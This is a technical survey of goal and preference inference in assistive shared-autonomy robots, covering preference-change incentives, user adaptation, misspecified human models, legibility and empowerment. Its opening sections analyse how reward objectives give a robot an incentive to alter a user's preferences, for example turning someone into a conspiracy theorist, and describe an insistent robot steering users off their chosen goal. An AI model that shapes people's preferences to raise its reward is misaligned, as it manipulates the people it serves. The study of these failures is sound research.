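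| User's preference | Score for feeding themselves | Score for being fed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6 | 2 |
| After the robot has fed them once | 3 | 9 |

Suppose there are three sessions, each scored by the preference the user holds at the time. Always feeding the user totals 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 and never feeding them totals 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so the robot scores higher by changing what the user wants. Under the original preference, always feeding totals 6 and never feeding totals 18. Under the later preference, the totals are 27 and 9. No policy is best under both preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

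The ambiguity remains even if we treat θ as part of the state and use a single reward function that depends on it. The obvious choice is to score each session by its own θ, which again gives 20 versus 18.

### How far ahead the robot plans

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened to θ if the robot had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for it changes the course of θ. This definition includes changes that are only a side effect of pursuing the objective.

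In the feeding example, the incentive depends on the number of sessions. Over one session, feeding the user scores 2 and the alternative scores 6. Over two, the scores are 11 and 12, and feeding first scores higher over three. A lower score for the first feeding only delays this point. If the user hated the first feeding enough to score it −100, feeding would still score higher from 37 sessions onwards, which takes less than a fortnight at three meals a day.

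Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions, where the robot can reliably trigger the change from one to the other and nothing reverses it. If the long-run average score per session after the change is higher than the best average without it (here 9 against 6), a robot that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to influence the person.

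Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve this problem, because the robot can then miss the long-term harm its influence does. Suppose another user scores being fed 7 and feeding themselves 6, but being fed once leaves them dispirited, so that they score every later meal 2 or less. A robot that considers one session at a time feeds them straight away, while one that considers the whole series lets them feed themselves until the last session, when there are no later meals to affect.

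A shared-autonomy robot that plans only to the end of one reaching movement probably has little incentive to change what its user wants. That incentive is more of a concern for a robot that learns from a user's ratings over months.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which specifies whose evaluation should count when θ changes. The table applies them to the three feeding sessions, on the assumption that a user the robot never feeds keeps their original preference.

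| Objective | What scores each session | Best policy for the original user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The user's θ in that session | Always feed (20 against 18) |
| Final reward | The θ the user ends up with | Always feed (27 against 18) |
| Myopic reward | The user's current θ, with no regard for later sessions | Never feed (6 against 2 in each session) |
| Initial reward | The θ the user started with | Never feed (18 against 6) |
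| Privileged reward | One θ that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice |
| Natural shifts reward | The θ the user would have had without the robot | Never feed (18 against 6) |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's θ in that session, but the robot may not alter the course of θ | Never feed |
| ParetoUD | Every θ the user could reach; none may score the robot's policy below doing nothing | Never feed |

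Real-time, final and myopic reward all rely on a preference that the robot can alter. Final reward permits the most influence of the three, because it gives the user's earlier objections no weight. Even in a single session, feeding earns the highest final reward, because the changed user scores it 9 in retrospect. A robot trained on ratings that users give afterwards could have a similar incentive. Myopic reward rules out influence that raises reward only later, but permits influence that raises it immediately, as with the dispirited user. It also rules out useful help that takes several steps to raise reward.

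Initial and privileged reward both fix one θ in advance. Under initial reward, the robot ignores any later change in what the person wants, however well founded. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot over repeated sessions. One participant at first did not want the robot to deal with bystanders, but later found it more effective at asking them to move. A robot that optimised this participant's initial preference would never have taken over that task.

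A robot that optimises a fixed θ may still change what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that optimises his initial preference turns him into an unhappy poet and keeps him writing. Privileged reward has the same problem if the designer chooses the θ he had before he became a poet.

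Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all use what would happen without the robot as their baseline. Natural shifts reward accounts for changes of mind that would have happened anyway, but doesn't count the benefit of helping someone develop beyond them. It also leads to the unhappy poet, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. Constrained real-time reward forbids the robot from altering how θ would otherwise develop, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

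ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the paper's own proposal. It permits influence if the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every θ the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be improved under one θ without a loss under another. If the robot could hold the plate steady, adding 1 to the score for self-feeding under both preferences, the totals would rise from 18 to 21 and from 9 to 12, so the robot would do this. ParetoUD would not allow it to feed the user even once, because each feeding lowers the total by 4 under the original preference. Each of the other seven objectives can lead to a policy that is worse than having no robot under at least one θ.

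Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Their evidence is a set of small constructed examples in which the robot knows every θ and how it changes. These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real users. A real robot would also have to learn the possible values of θ, which makes the problem harder.

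### Influence that the person has asked for

If we swap the labels in the feeding example, most people would welcome the robot's influence. Suppose a carer feeds a stroke patient, who scores being fed 6 and practising with a spoon 2. After one practice session with the robot, the patient scores practising 9 and being fed 3. The numbers are the same as before, so the objectives that stopped the robot from feeding the first user also stop it from starting the patient's practice.

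Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two examples. In one, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman off the couch to exercise. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no general rule based only on the scores and transitions can forbid one and permit the other.

The stroke patient, however, may have asked for the change. DR-MDPs cannot directly represent such a request because their reward functions score actions but not changes in θ. The paper suggests that letting reward functions score these changes might help. If the patient assigned a value of 20 to becoming someone who prefers to feed themselves, practice would score higher, 26 to 18, even under their original preference.

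Rehabilitation robots already have to counteract what patients do in the moment. When a robot guides a movement and the errors stay small, patients gradually and automatically reduce their effort, which therapists call slacking. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* argues that robots must prevent this, because recovery depends on effort. It compares the problem to an older therapy in which patients wore a mitt on their good hand so that they had to use the weaker one. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis of clinical data in which patients who slacked more recovered less movement. This is a correlation, but it supports giving patients less help than they would accept.

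A person's past request does not always settle what an assistant should do now. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether a system should follow a change in someone's preferences depends on what caused the change. A patient who wants to skip practice may be tired, or may have decided that the recovery isn't worth the effort, and the robot can't tell which from the refusal alone.

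### When people adapt but still want the same thing

Slacking also shows that people can change how they act around a robot without changing what they want. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes a controller that used each stroke patient's reaching errors to model how much force the patient could not produce. The patients let the robot do most of the lifting. Such a model can easily count withheld effort as weakness. The designers then made the robot reduce its force whenever the errors were small, and the patients worked harder, while their errors grew only slightly.

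Goal inference has a similar weakness because it usually assumes that people steer as they would without help. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested this assumption with 24 participants, most of them students. Participants used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles. They steered alone, with their commands and the robot's blended equally, or with the robot fully controlling the movement and using their key presses only to infer their goal.

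Participants described different strategies in each condition. When working alone, some moved along diagonals or aimed for bubbles near the edges. With the blend, many steered towards clusters of bubbles. When the robot controlled the movement, participants pressed keys for significantly less of the time than in either other condition. In a second study, in a public space, participants used a robot arm to pick up a cup while its assistance pulled towards the wrong places, and they succeeded by steering against it.

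The two cups show how such corrections mislead the robot. Both are reached by moving forward at 10 cm/s, while also moving 4 cm/s left for the water or 4 cm/s right for the tea. Suppose the user instead wants a glass of juice straight ahead, but the robot has guessed tea and has half the control. To move straight ahead, the user has to command 10 cm/s forward and 4 cm/s left, which is what an unassisted person would do to reach the water. If the robot then changes its guess to water and pulls left, the user has to push right, as an unassisted person would to reach the tea.

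Showing people the robot's guess changes their behaviour as well. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, ran studies with 25 people online and ten who steered a real arm. When a display showed the probability the robot gave to each goal, people gave fewer commands. The researchers therefore changed the human model, so that the cost of a command a_H for someone with goal θ is

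(change in distance to θ) + b(θ) · ‖a_H‖

where b(θ) is the displayed probability of that goal and ‖a_H‖ is the size of the command. Effort counts for more when the robot already has the right goal, so a person whose goal is on the display has less reason to push.

For simplicity, suppose the user can either push one unit towards their goal or do nothing, with β = 2, and the display shows 0.9 for water and 0.1 for tea. A push has a net cost of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 for a water drinker and −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 for a tea drinker, while doing nothing has a cost of 0. Both gain by pushing, but the tea drinker gains more, so the water drinker does nothing 45% of the time and the tea drinker only 14%. One moment without a push raises the robot's belief in water from 0.90 to 0.97. In the model without a display, effort always counts in full, so both are equally likely to do nothing and the belief stays at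 0.90.

In a further study by Hoegerman and colleagues, a robot with both the display and the revised model did better than robots with only one. But a user may also stop pushing because they are tired, and the revised model would count that as agreement.

People can also adapt deliberately to how they think a system learns. Participants in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) received one of three descriptions of how a recommendation algorithm learned their preferences, and they changed their behaviour accordingly. Nearly half reported doing something similar on the platforms they use. A robot's user might likewise exaggerate a command because they expect the robot to underestimate it.

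### Giving in or changing one's mind

Adaptation is hardest to separate from preference change when the robot resists the person's choice. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) asked 51 people to clear two bottles from a table with a joystick-controlled arm. Each participant chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other one as the better choice. One version of the robot helped with whichever bottle the participant steered towards. Another estimated the participant's adaptability, meaning the probability that they would adopt the robot's goal. It kept moving towards its own bottle if the participant seemed adaptable, and otherwise followed the participant's choice.

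In the last of three trials with the insistent robot, nine of 16 participants steered to the bottle they had not chosen, and 12 did so in at least one trial. Only two of 17 changed goals with the compliant robot, which followed their lead. Of the people who switched with the insistent robot, only one gave a reason unrelated to it. Participants did not trust the insistent robot significantly less than the compliant one, so low trust may not be a reliable sign that a robot is influencing people.

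Nikolaidis and colleagues meant this influence to help in cases such as a user choosing a bottle that is too heavy to lift. Their results show that the robot changed what people did, but not whether it changed what they wanted. Participants probably cared little which bottle came first, and the researchers had told them that the robot had "a mind of its own".

A robot that ignores its own influence will treat such behaviour as stronger evidence of the user's original preference than it is. If the arm sets off towards the tea and the user pushes along with it, a robot with β = 2 raises its probability that the user wanted tea all along from 0.5 to 0.88. But if half of all water drinkers would go along with the robot, the correct probability is 0.64. Further pushes towards the tea could never raise it above 0.67, because water drinkers who have gone along with the robot now push just as tea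 drinkers do.

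## Detecting a wrong model of the person and limiting the harm

Most of the corrections described so far deal with a known problem. For example, a designer can lower β if the user is known to have a tremor, or make the robot forget old evidence if the user often changes goals. But a few odd pushes could come from a tremor, a habit, a change of mind or a reach for something that isn't on the robot's list. Even when the cause is unclear, the robot can check how well its model fits, ask the user, show its guess, and help less when it is unsure.

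### Estimating β along with the goal

Suppose another user wants a glass of juice that stands between the two cups and, like the sugar bowl behind the tea, is missing from the robot's list of goals. They steer roughly straight ahead with small corrections, making 12 pushes to the left and 8 to the right. With β fixed at 2, the four extra left pushes bring the log-odds on water to 8, a probability of 0.9997.

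The robot can instead treat β as unknown and estimate it together with θ. If water is the better-fitting goal, the best-fitting value is

β = ln(left pushes / right pushes)

which is 0.41 here. If the pushes alternate, it is 0, meaning that they fit either cup no better than coin tosses would. The fitted value is still too generous, because it makes the more common direction look as deliberate as possible. A more careful robot keeps a belief about β as well. The last row of the table assumes that β = 2 and β = 0 were equally likely at the start.

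| How the robot treats β | Belief in water after 12 left and 8 right pushes |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed at 2 | 0.9997 |
| Best-fitting value, 0.41 | 0.835 |
| Either 2 or 0, weighted by how well each fits | 0.502 |

With a threshold of 0.8, only the third robot holds back.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a quadcopter flying near a walking person. When the person moved in ways the model could not explain, the estimated β fell and the predictions of where they would go spread out, so the quadcopter planned for more possibilities. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied it to reward inference on a seven-jointed arm that learned from demonstrations and from people pushing it. If someone pushes the arm for a reason that none of the robot's candidate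 rewards includes, a standard method still attributes the push to one of them. The paper's method learns less from input that no candidate explains well.

This check misses mistakes that fit a wrong candidate. The user who wants water but believes the controls are reversed might push right 18 times out of 20. The best fit is then that they want tea with β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which makes them look slightly more reliable than the robot expected. The check also misses a user who wants the sugar bowl behind the tea, because every push towards the bowl is also a good push towards the tea. It helps with weaker biases. If the user who has difficulty pushing left makes 12 right pushes and 8 left ones, the fitted β is only 0.41, which is a reason for caution.

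### Learning how the person acts

A robot could also try to learn a better model of the person. Every method for doing this has to add data or assumptions, because behaviour alone can't separate a person's planner from their reward.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict what a person would do, given a task and a reward function. One version of the method needed some tasks with known rewards, and the other assumed that the person was close to optimal. In simulations, learning how the person plans could beat assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that robots will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the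 foreseeable future.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from the fact that people often repeat their mistakes. The usual Boltzmann model treats each action as a fresh draw, so past mistakes say nothing about future ones. Their model draws a whole policy π once:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. The person then keeps to that policy, so the robot can learn their habits as it watches.

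In a simplified version of the cups example, suppose the robot knows that the user wants water and assigns a 5% probability that the user has the controls reversed. One push to the right raises this to 28%, a second to 74% and a third to over 95%, so the robot then predicts that the next push will also go right. After the same three pushes, a robot with the usual model would still put the probability of a wrong push at only 12%.

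Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. It predicted people's actions and supported collaboration with them about as well as models that imitate recorded human play, while using far less human data. However, the robot has to know the reward, because a run of right pushes could also come from an ordinary tea drinker.

### Keeping the learning rule stable

A robot that learns from corrections during a task often has no time for a full Bayes update. It keeps a single estimate θ̂ and adjusts it after each correction:

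θ̂_new = θ̂ + η g

Here g is the change the correction suggests and η is the step size. Suppose the user wants the arm to carry a cup 30 cm above the table, and the robot's estimate is 40 cm. Any step that lowers the estimate by less than 20 cm brings it closer to 30 cm. A clumsy shove that lowers it by 25 cm leaves it at 15 cm, which increases the error from 10 cm to 15 cm. If the user keeps overshooting, the estimate may never settle.

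Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) address this in *StROL* ("Stabilized and Robust Online Learning"). They treat the estimate θ̂ as a system that changes over time and should settle at the true θ, and analyse it with a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that is zero only when the estimate equals θ, so if it keeps falling towards zero, the estimate converges to θ. The squared error (θ − θ̂)² can serve as this function. In the example, it falls whenever the step goes in the right direction and is less than twice the error.

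The robot can't check this condition during use because it doesn't know θ. StROL instead modifies the learning rule in advance so that the estimate converges for a wider range of noisy and biased inputs. In simulations and a user study, it produced more accurate estimates and less regret than other online methods. But no learning rule can help if two people with different preferences give identical corrections, because the rule will move the estimate the same way for both.

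### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Sometimes the robot can work out what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches an arm to carry coffee past a laptop. The person holds the cup upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to show that they do.

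To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

where φᵢ(ξ) is the total of feature i along the movement ξ. Because βᵢ and θᵢ appear only as a product, a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) and one who didn't attend to it (βᵢ = 0) behave identically.

Their method looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had attended to them. It uses simulated demonstrations to learn what variation to expect when a person pursues a feature and when they ignore it. If the observed variation is ten times as likely when the person ignores the feature, a 50% probability that they ignored it rises to 91%. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about. The robot then names the uncertain feature and requests new demonstrations. When it learns from these,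 it gives the named feature a high β and the others a low one, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method generally recovered the reward better than asking about random features. The researchers then told twelve people all four goals of the task and had them teach a real robot arm by moving it by hand. The robot requested demonstrations without comment, after showing the movement it had learned so far, or after naming the feature.

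| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change in normalised reward | Workload (0–100) | Participants who preferred it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its learned movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The extra demonstrations helped only when the explanation named the feature, and even then the gain was small. The differences in workload were not statistically significant. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But the robot can justify the weighting only if it knows what the user was attending to, and people who had only watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem. The explanation always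 named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find it.

Users can also give feedback without stopping to teach. In Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot passes pizza ingredients to a person, who can press buttons to approve or disapprove of its actions. The robot treats approval as the person choosing its action over the alternatives, and disapproval as the person choosing some alternative. It combines this feedback with what it infers from the person's own actions. Using both improved its estimates of the person's preferences in simulation, and tests with real users showed a similar trend.

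For the user with reversed controls, the second source of evidence could reveal the mistake, but only if the robot detects that the two sources conflict. After three right pushes, the odds on tea are 403 to 1. If button presses are correct 95% of the time, one press of disapproval as the arm heads for the tea divides those odds by 19, which still leaves the robot's belief in tea at 0.955. After ten right pushes, it would take seven presses to make water more likely. A robot that only multiplies the evidence may therefore overrule the user's clearest signal. It would be better for the robot to treat the disagreement as a sign that its model of the user is wrong.

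### Proposing something the user can judge

A robot can also propose a plan and let the user accept or reject it. Checking a plan takes effort, so a user may reject one they would have liked. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this for AI assistants that suggest edits, plans or designs. The probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ [ΔV − ρ d²]))

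where ΔV is how much the proposal would improve matters for the user, d is how far it departs from the current situation, ρ is how costly such departures are to evaluate, and κ plays the role of β.

For example, a robot proposes to rearrange a whole kitchen, with d = 4, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. It considers the change equally likely to be worth 6 or −2 to the user, who says no. If the robot ignores the effort of evaluating the proposal, it becomes 99.7% sure that the user dislikes the plan. If it accounts for that effort, it becomes only 53% sure, because even a user who would benefit says no 88% of the time. A user would accept a proposal to move one shelf, with d = 1 and a benefit of 2, 82% of the time.

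The proposals that reveal most about ρ are ones the user will probably reject. In an example from Zhu and colleagues with ΔV = d, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the user accepts half the time at d = 2. The information about ρ peaks near d = 3, where it is three times as high as at d = 2, but the user accepts only 18% of the time.

Their planner looks two proposals ahead and accounts for what it would learn from each answer. They tested it on simulated users who had to reach one of four hidden goals within five proposals. When proposals were hard to evaluate, it succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best planner that looked only one step ahead. When they were easier to evaluate, it had no advantage. In a second task, designed so that an early test proposal would help, it succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for a planner that also looked two steps ahead but did not account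 for what it would learn.

The planner's objective counts only the value of the final result, not the user's effort in reading and rejecting proposals. That effort could outweigh the benefit for a user who tires easily. No real users took part in the study.

### Showing the robot's guess

Users can correct a wrong guess sooner if they can see it. The difficulty with two objects in nearly the same direction is that the efficient movement towards one looks like a movement towards the other. *Legible Shared Autonomy* therefore scores each possible robot movement a_R by how clearly it points to the robot's best guess θ̂:

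L(a_R) = ln P(a_R | θ̂) − ln P(a_R | θ′)

where θ′ is the other goal that best explains the same movement. A movement that a water drinker and a tea drinker would be equally likely to make scores 0. One that is 7.4 times as likely from a water drinker scores 2. The robot then chooses the movement with the best weighted sum of this score and progress towards the goal.

Twenty people tried the method on a screen with two targets close together. Halfway through each trial, the researchers paused the system and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants answered correctly 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With a moderate weight on clarity, accuracy rose to 96%. Doubling the weight raised it only to 99%, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

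On a real arm with two boxes 8 cm apart, 15 participants used 27% less joystick input with the clearer movements, but the average trial lengthened from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. The studies did not examine what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal, and the paper warns that a clear, forceful movement could make such an error harder to ignore. The arm also takes full control when the user releases the joystick, so a user who lets go because they are tired would leave the robot to pursue whatever goal it has inferred.

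A robot can convey its guess on a screen or by voice, without taking a detour. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) kept the inference and the assistance the same and changed only what 25 participants saw or heard. The robot showed or spoke either its top guess or every candidate goal with its probability. Compared with no feedback, all four versions made the inferred goal match the real one more often and change less often. The versions did not differ significantly on either measure, so the top guess alone was enough.

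More detail was sometimes a burden. When putting groceries on a shelf, 52% of participants preferred to see all the probabilities, but only 16% did when sorting recycling on a cluttered table. For the recycling task, 48% preferred a single box around the top guess. Hardly anyone chose the spoken probabilities. Only the single box significantly increased trust, and only in the recycling task. The participants came from a university campus, and Belsare and colleagues note that users with motor impairments still need to test the designs.

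### Helping less when the goal is uncertain

However the robot arrives at its belief, it can limit the harm of a wrong guess by taking less control when it is unsure. Let b be its belief in its best guess and α its share of control. Suppose that withholding help from a correct guess costs (1 − α)², and that helping with a wrong guess costs 4α², because the user has to fight the arm. The expected cost is then lowest at

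α = b / (b + 4(1 − b))

With no pushes, b = 0.5 and the robot's best share of control is 0.2. The best share rises to 0.65 after one push towards water and to 0.93 after two. A robot that took full control after the first push would have an expected loss of 0.48, compared with 0.31 at the best share.

Farhadi and colleagues prove a more general version. Under their assumptions, the best share falls as the entropy of the belief rises, and increases where obstacles leave little room for error. One assumption is that help towards the true goal is worth more than the average over all goals. Their system, BRACE, uses both the belief and the surroundings, and adjusts the inference during training according to how well the assistance works. The table compares BRACE with other types of control in their cursor study.

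| Type of control | Success | Time per trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| User sets the robot's share | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Learned assistance without an explicit belief | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| Assistance only when the robot's action seems better | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

The reported 36.3% improvement over no assistance is relative, and amounts to 26 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the belief with equal probabilities for every goal, the success rate fell by 7.4% and trials took 26.9% longer, so the belief contributed. In a simulated task with simulated users, an arm placed a cube in one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, and the better of two rival methods succeeded 74% of the time.

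This protection depends on the belief being accurate. After the user with reversed controls pushes right three times, b is 0.998 for tea and the formula gives the robot 99% of the control. Farhadi and colleagues calibrated the robot's confidence to match how often it was correct, but they used recordings of people who may move very differently from this user.

### Telling the errors apart

A low β indicates that the model fits badly, but not why. Ten left pushes and ten right pushes give β = 0 in any order. If all the left pushes came first, each half fits β = 2 or higher, and a switch in preference is the better explanation. With β = 2, a model with one switch makes this sequence over 4,000 times as likely as random pushing does, even after allowing for the 19 points at which the switch could have happened. If the pushes alternate between left and right throughout, a single switch does not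 explain them.

The robot can ask the user to steer to a named cup a few times to test whether they have trouble with the controls or want something missing from its list of possible goals. If the user does this well but looks random in ordinary use, the goal is probably missing, and the robot needs new candidates. In Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, a vision-language model is given one to three demonstrations and writes short programs that describe what the person may have intended, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size. A planner scores how sensible the demonstrations would be under each program, and the model uses the scores to write better programs. Success in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than with methods that used a vision-language model without this scoring.

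New candidates would also help with the sugar bowl, but β would never drop and prompt the robot to look for them, because every push is consistent with the user wanting the tea. So the robot has to offer "something else" as an answer when it asks what the user wants.

| Cause | What the robot sees | What it wrongly concludes | Check that separates it from the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random slips | Contrary pushes scattered throughout, and a low fitted β | The user surely wants whichever cup the first few pushes favoured | Have the user steer to each named cup: most pushes are right, and errors are about equally common for both |
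| Consistent bias | Pushes that favour one cup, often with a high fitted β | The user wants that cup | Have the user steer to each named cup: most pushes go wrong for at least one, or the error rates differ clearly |
| Switched preference | A run of pushes towards one cup, then a run towards the other | The user still wants the first cup, or is pushing at random | Fit β to earlier and later pushes separately: it is high in both, but for different cups |
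| Missing candidate reward | Good control in the named-cup test but a low β in ordinary use, or steady pushes towards a listed object with the real goal behind it | The user wants the listed object that fits best | Add candidates and see whether one fits better, or ask a question that allows "something else" |

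## Empowerment as a way to help without inferring a goal

A robot could help the user who wants the sugar bowl behind the tea by moving the tea aside, so that the user can reach either one. It could do this even if the bowl is not on its list of goals. This kind of help gives people more control over what happens next, whatever their goal is. To choose such actions, the robot needs a measure of control, and the usual one comes from information theory.

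### What an action reveals about its result

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the form that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) give in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's action and S is the resulting state. H(S) is the entropy of S when the action is unknown, and H(S | A) is the average entropy that remains once the action is known.

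Suppose a user pushes the joystick left or right equally often, and the hand ends up at the water or the tea. Without seeing the push, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. If the arm always goes to the cup the user chose, seeing the push removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the joystick is unplugged and the arm picks a cup at random, seeing the push removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0. If the arm goes to the wrong cup 12% of the time, 0.53 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.47 bits.

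Empowerment depends only on how well the user's push predicts where the hand will go, whereas goal inference treats the push as evidence of what the user wants. A robot that steadied the unreliable arm would raise the user's control from 0.47 bits to 1 bit without inferring which cup they wanted.

### Potential empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control as a general motive for artificial agents. They observed that money, social rank and, for a bacterium, a high concentration of sugar all bring more options. Counting the available actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. They therefore measured how much information a sequence of actions could carry about the state that follows it:

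E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions, starting from state s, and Sₙ is the state after the last of them. The maximum, called potential empowerment, is taken over every way of choosing the sequence, including at random with any probabilities. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) explains that the way of choosing that reaches the maximum is used only to score the state, not to predict what the person will do. The formula contains neither θ nor β.

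In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one result. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the resulting state, so H(S | A) is 0 and only H(S) remains. This entropy is highest when all N reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. Empowerment therefore depends only on how many distinguishable states the agent can reach (*Empowerment – an Introduction*, 2013).

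Suppose a box blocks a doorway, and a wheelchair user can reach only the bed and the desk. Their potential empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a robot moves the box and the user can then reach eight places, their potential empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Clearing a second doorway that leads to eight more places would add only one more bit, because each doubling of the options adds one bit.

The number of reachable states is often much smaller than the number of action sequences. In a 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, an agent can move in four directions or stand still, which gives 3,125 sequences of five actions. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on where it starts, so those sequences lead to only 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best.

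The designer still has to choose how many moves ahead to measure empowerment. If the blocked doorway is six moves away, clearing it does not change the user's empowerment over five moves. If the horizon is so long that the user can reach every place from anywhere, all positions score the same and the robot cannot use empowerment to choose between them.

The designer also decides what counts as a different state. In one version of the grid, the agent can push a box. Empowerment is higher near the box if the state includes the box's position, because the agent can leave the box in different places, but the box makes no difference if the state includes only the agent's position. The designer may count some influence that is irrelevant to anything the person could want.

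### Effective empowerment

Potential empowerment counts places the person could go, even if they never go there. Effective empowerment is the same mutual information, calculated from the person's actual behaviour instead of maximised over possible behaviours. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the 2024 paper that introduced ESR, defines it as the information that the person's current action carries about a future state when the person and robot behave as they usually do. The future state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The full objective sums this information over time, discounting later terms.

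If each of the wheelchair user's actions is a choice of destination, and they always get there, their effective empowerment is the entropy of the places they visit.

| Where the user goes once the doorway is clear | Potential empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight places equally often | 3 | 3 |
| Kitchen and bathroom equally often | 3 | 1 |
| Kitchen 90% of the time, bathroom 10% | 3 | 0.47 |
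| Always the kitchen | 3 | 0 |

If the user in the last row previously split their time equally between bed and desk, clearing the doorway raised their potential empowerment from 1 to 3 bits but lowered their effective empowerment from 1 to 0 bits.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, credit the distinction between potential and effective empowerment to earlier work by Capdepuy and illustrate it with a hiker. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment sets off down different trails. *Active Inference* (2026) gives Polani's example of a footballer in front of an open goal, who could kick the ball almost anywhere but will in practice shoot. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment for the same actions and horizon.

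Effective empowerment is practical to use because a robot can estimate it from observed behaviour, whereas the maximum also covers behaviour the person has never shown. AvE, the earlier of the two assistance methods, uses potential empowerment and avoids this problem by simulating random actions.

### How AvE works

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) believe the method in *AvE* was the first to use empowerment successfully with real people. They illustrate it with a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals may guess B and open only that door. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

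The robot learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h)

where s_a is the robot's state and s_h the person's. R_original covers whatever does not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the robot's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c_emp sets how much it counts. Because the robot maximises the total over time, it can accept a low score now to put the person in a better position later.

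To estimate empowerment in a given state, the robot runs simulations called rollouts:

1. It starts a simulation in that state.
2. It applies T actions chosen at random and records the final state.
3. It repeats this N times.
4. It scores how varied the N final states are.

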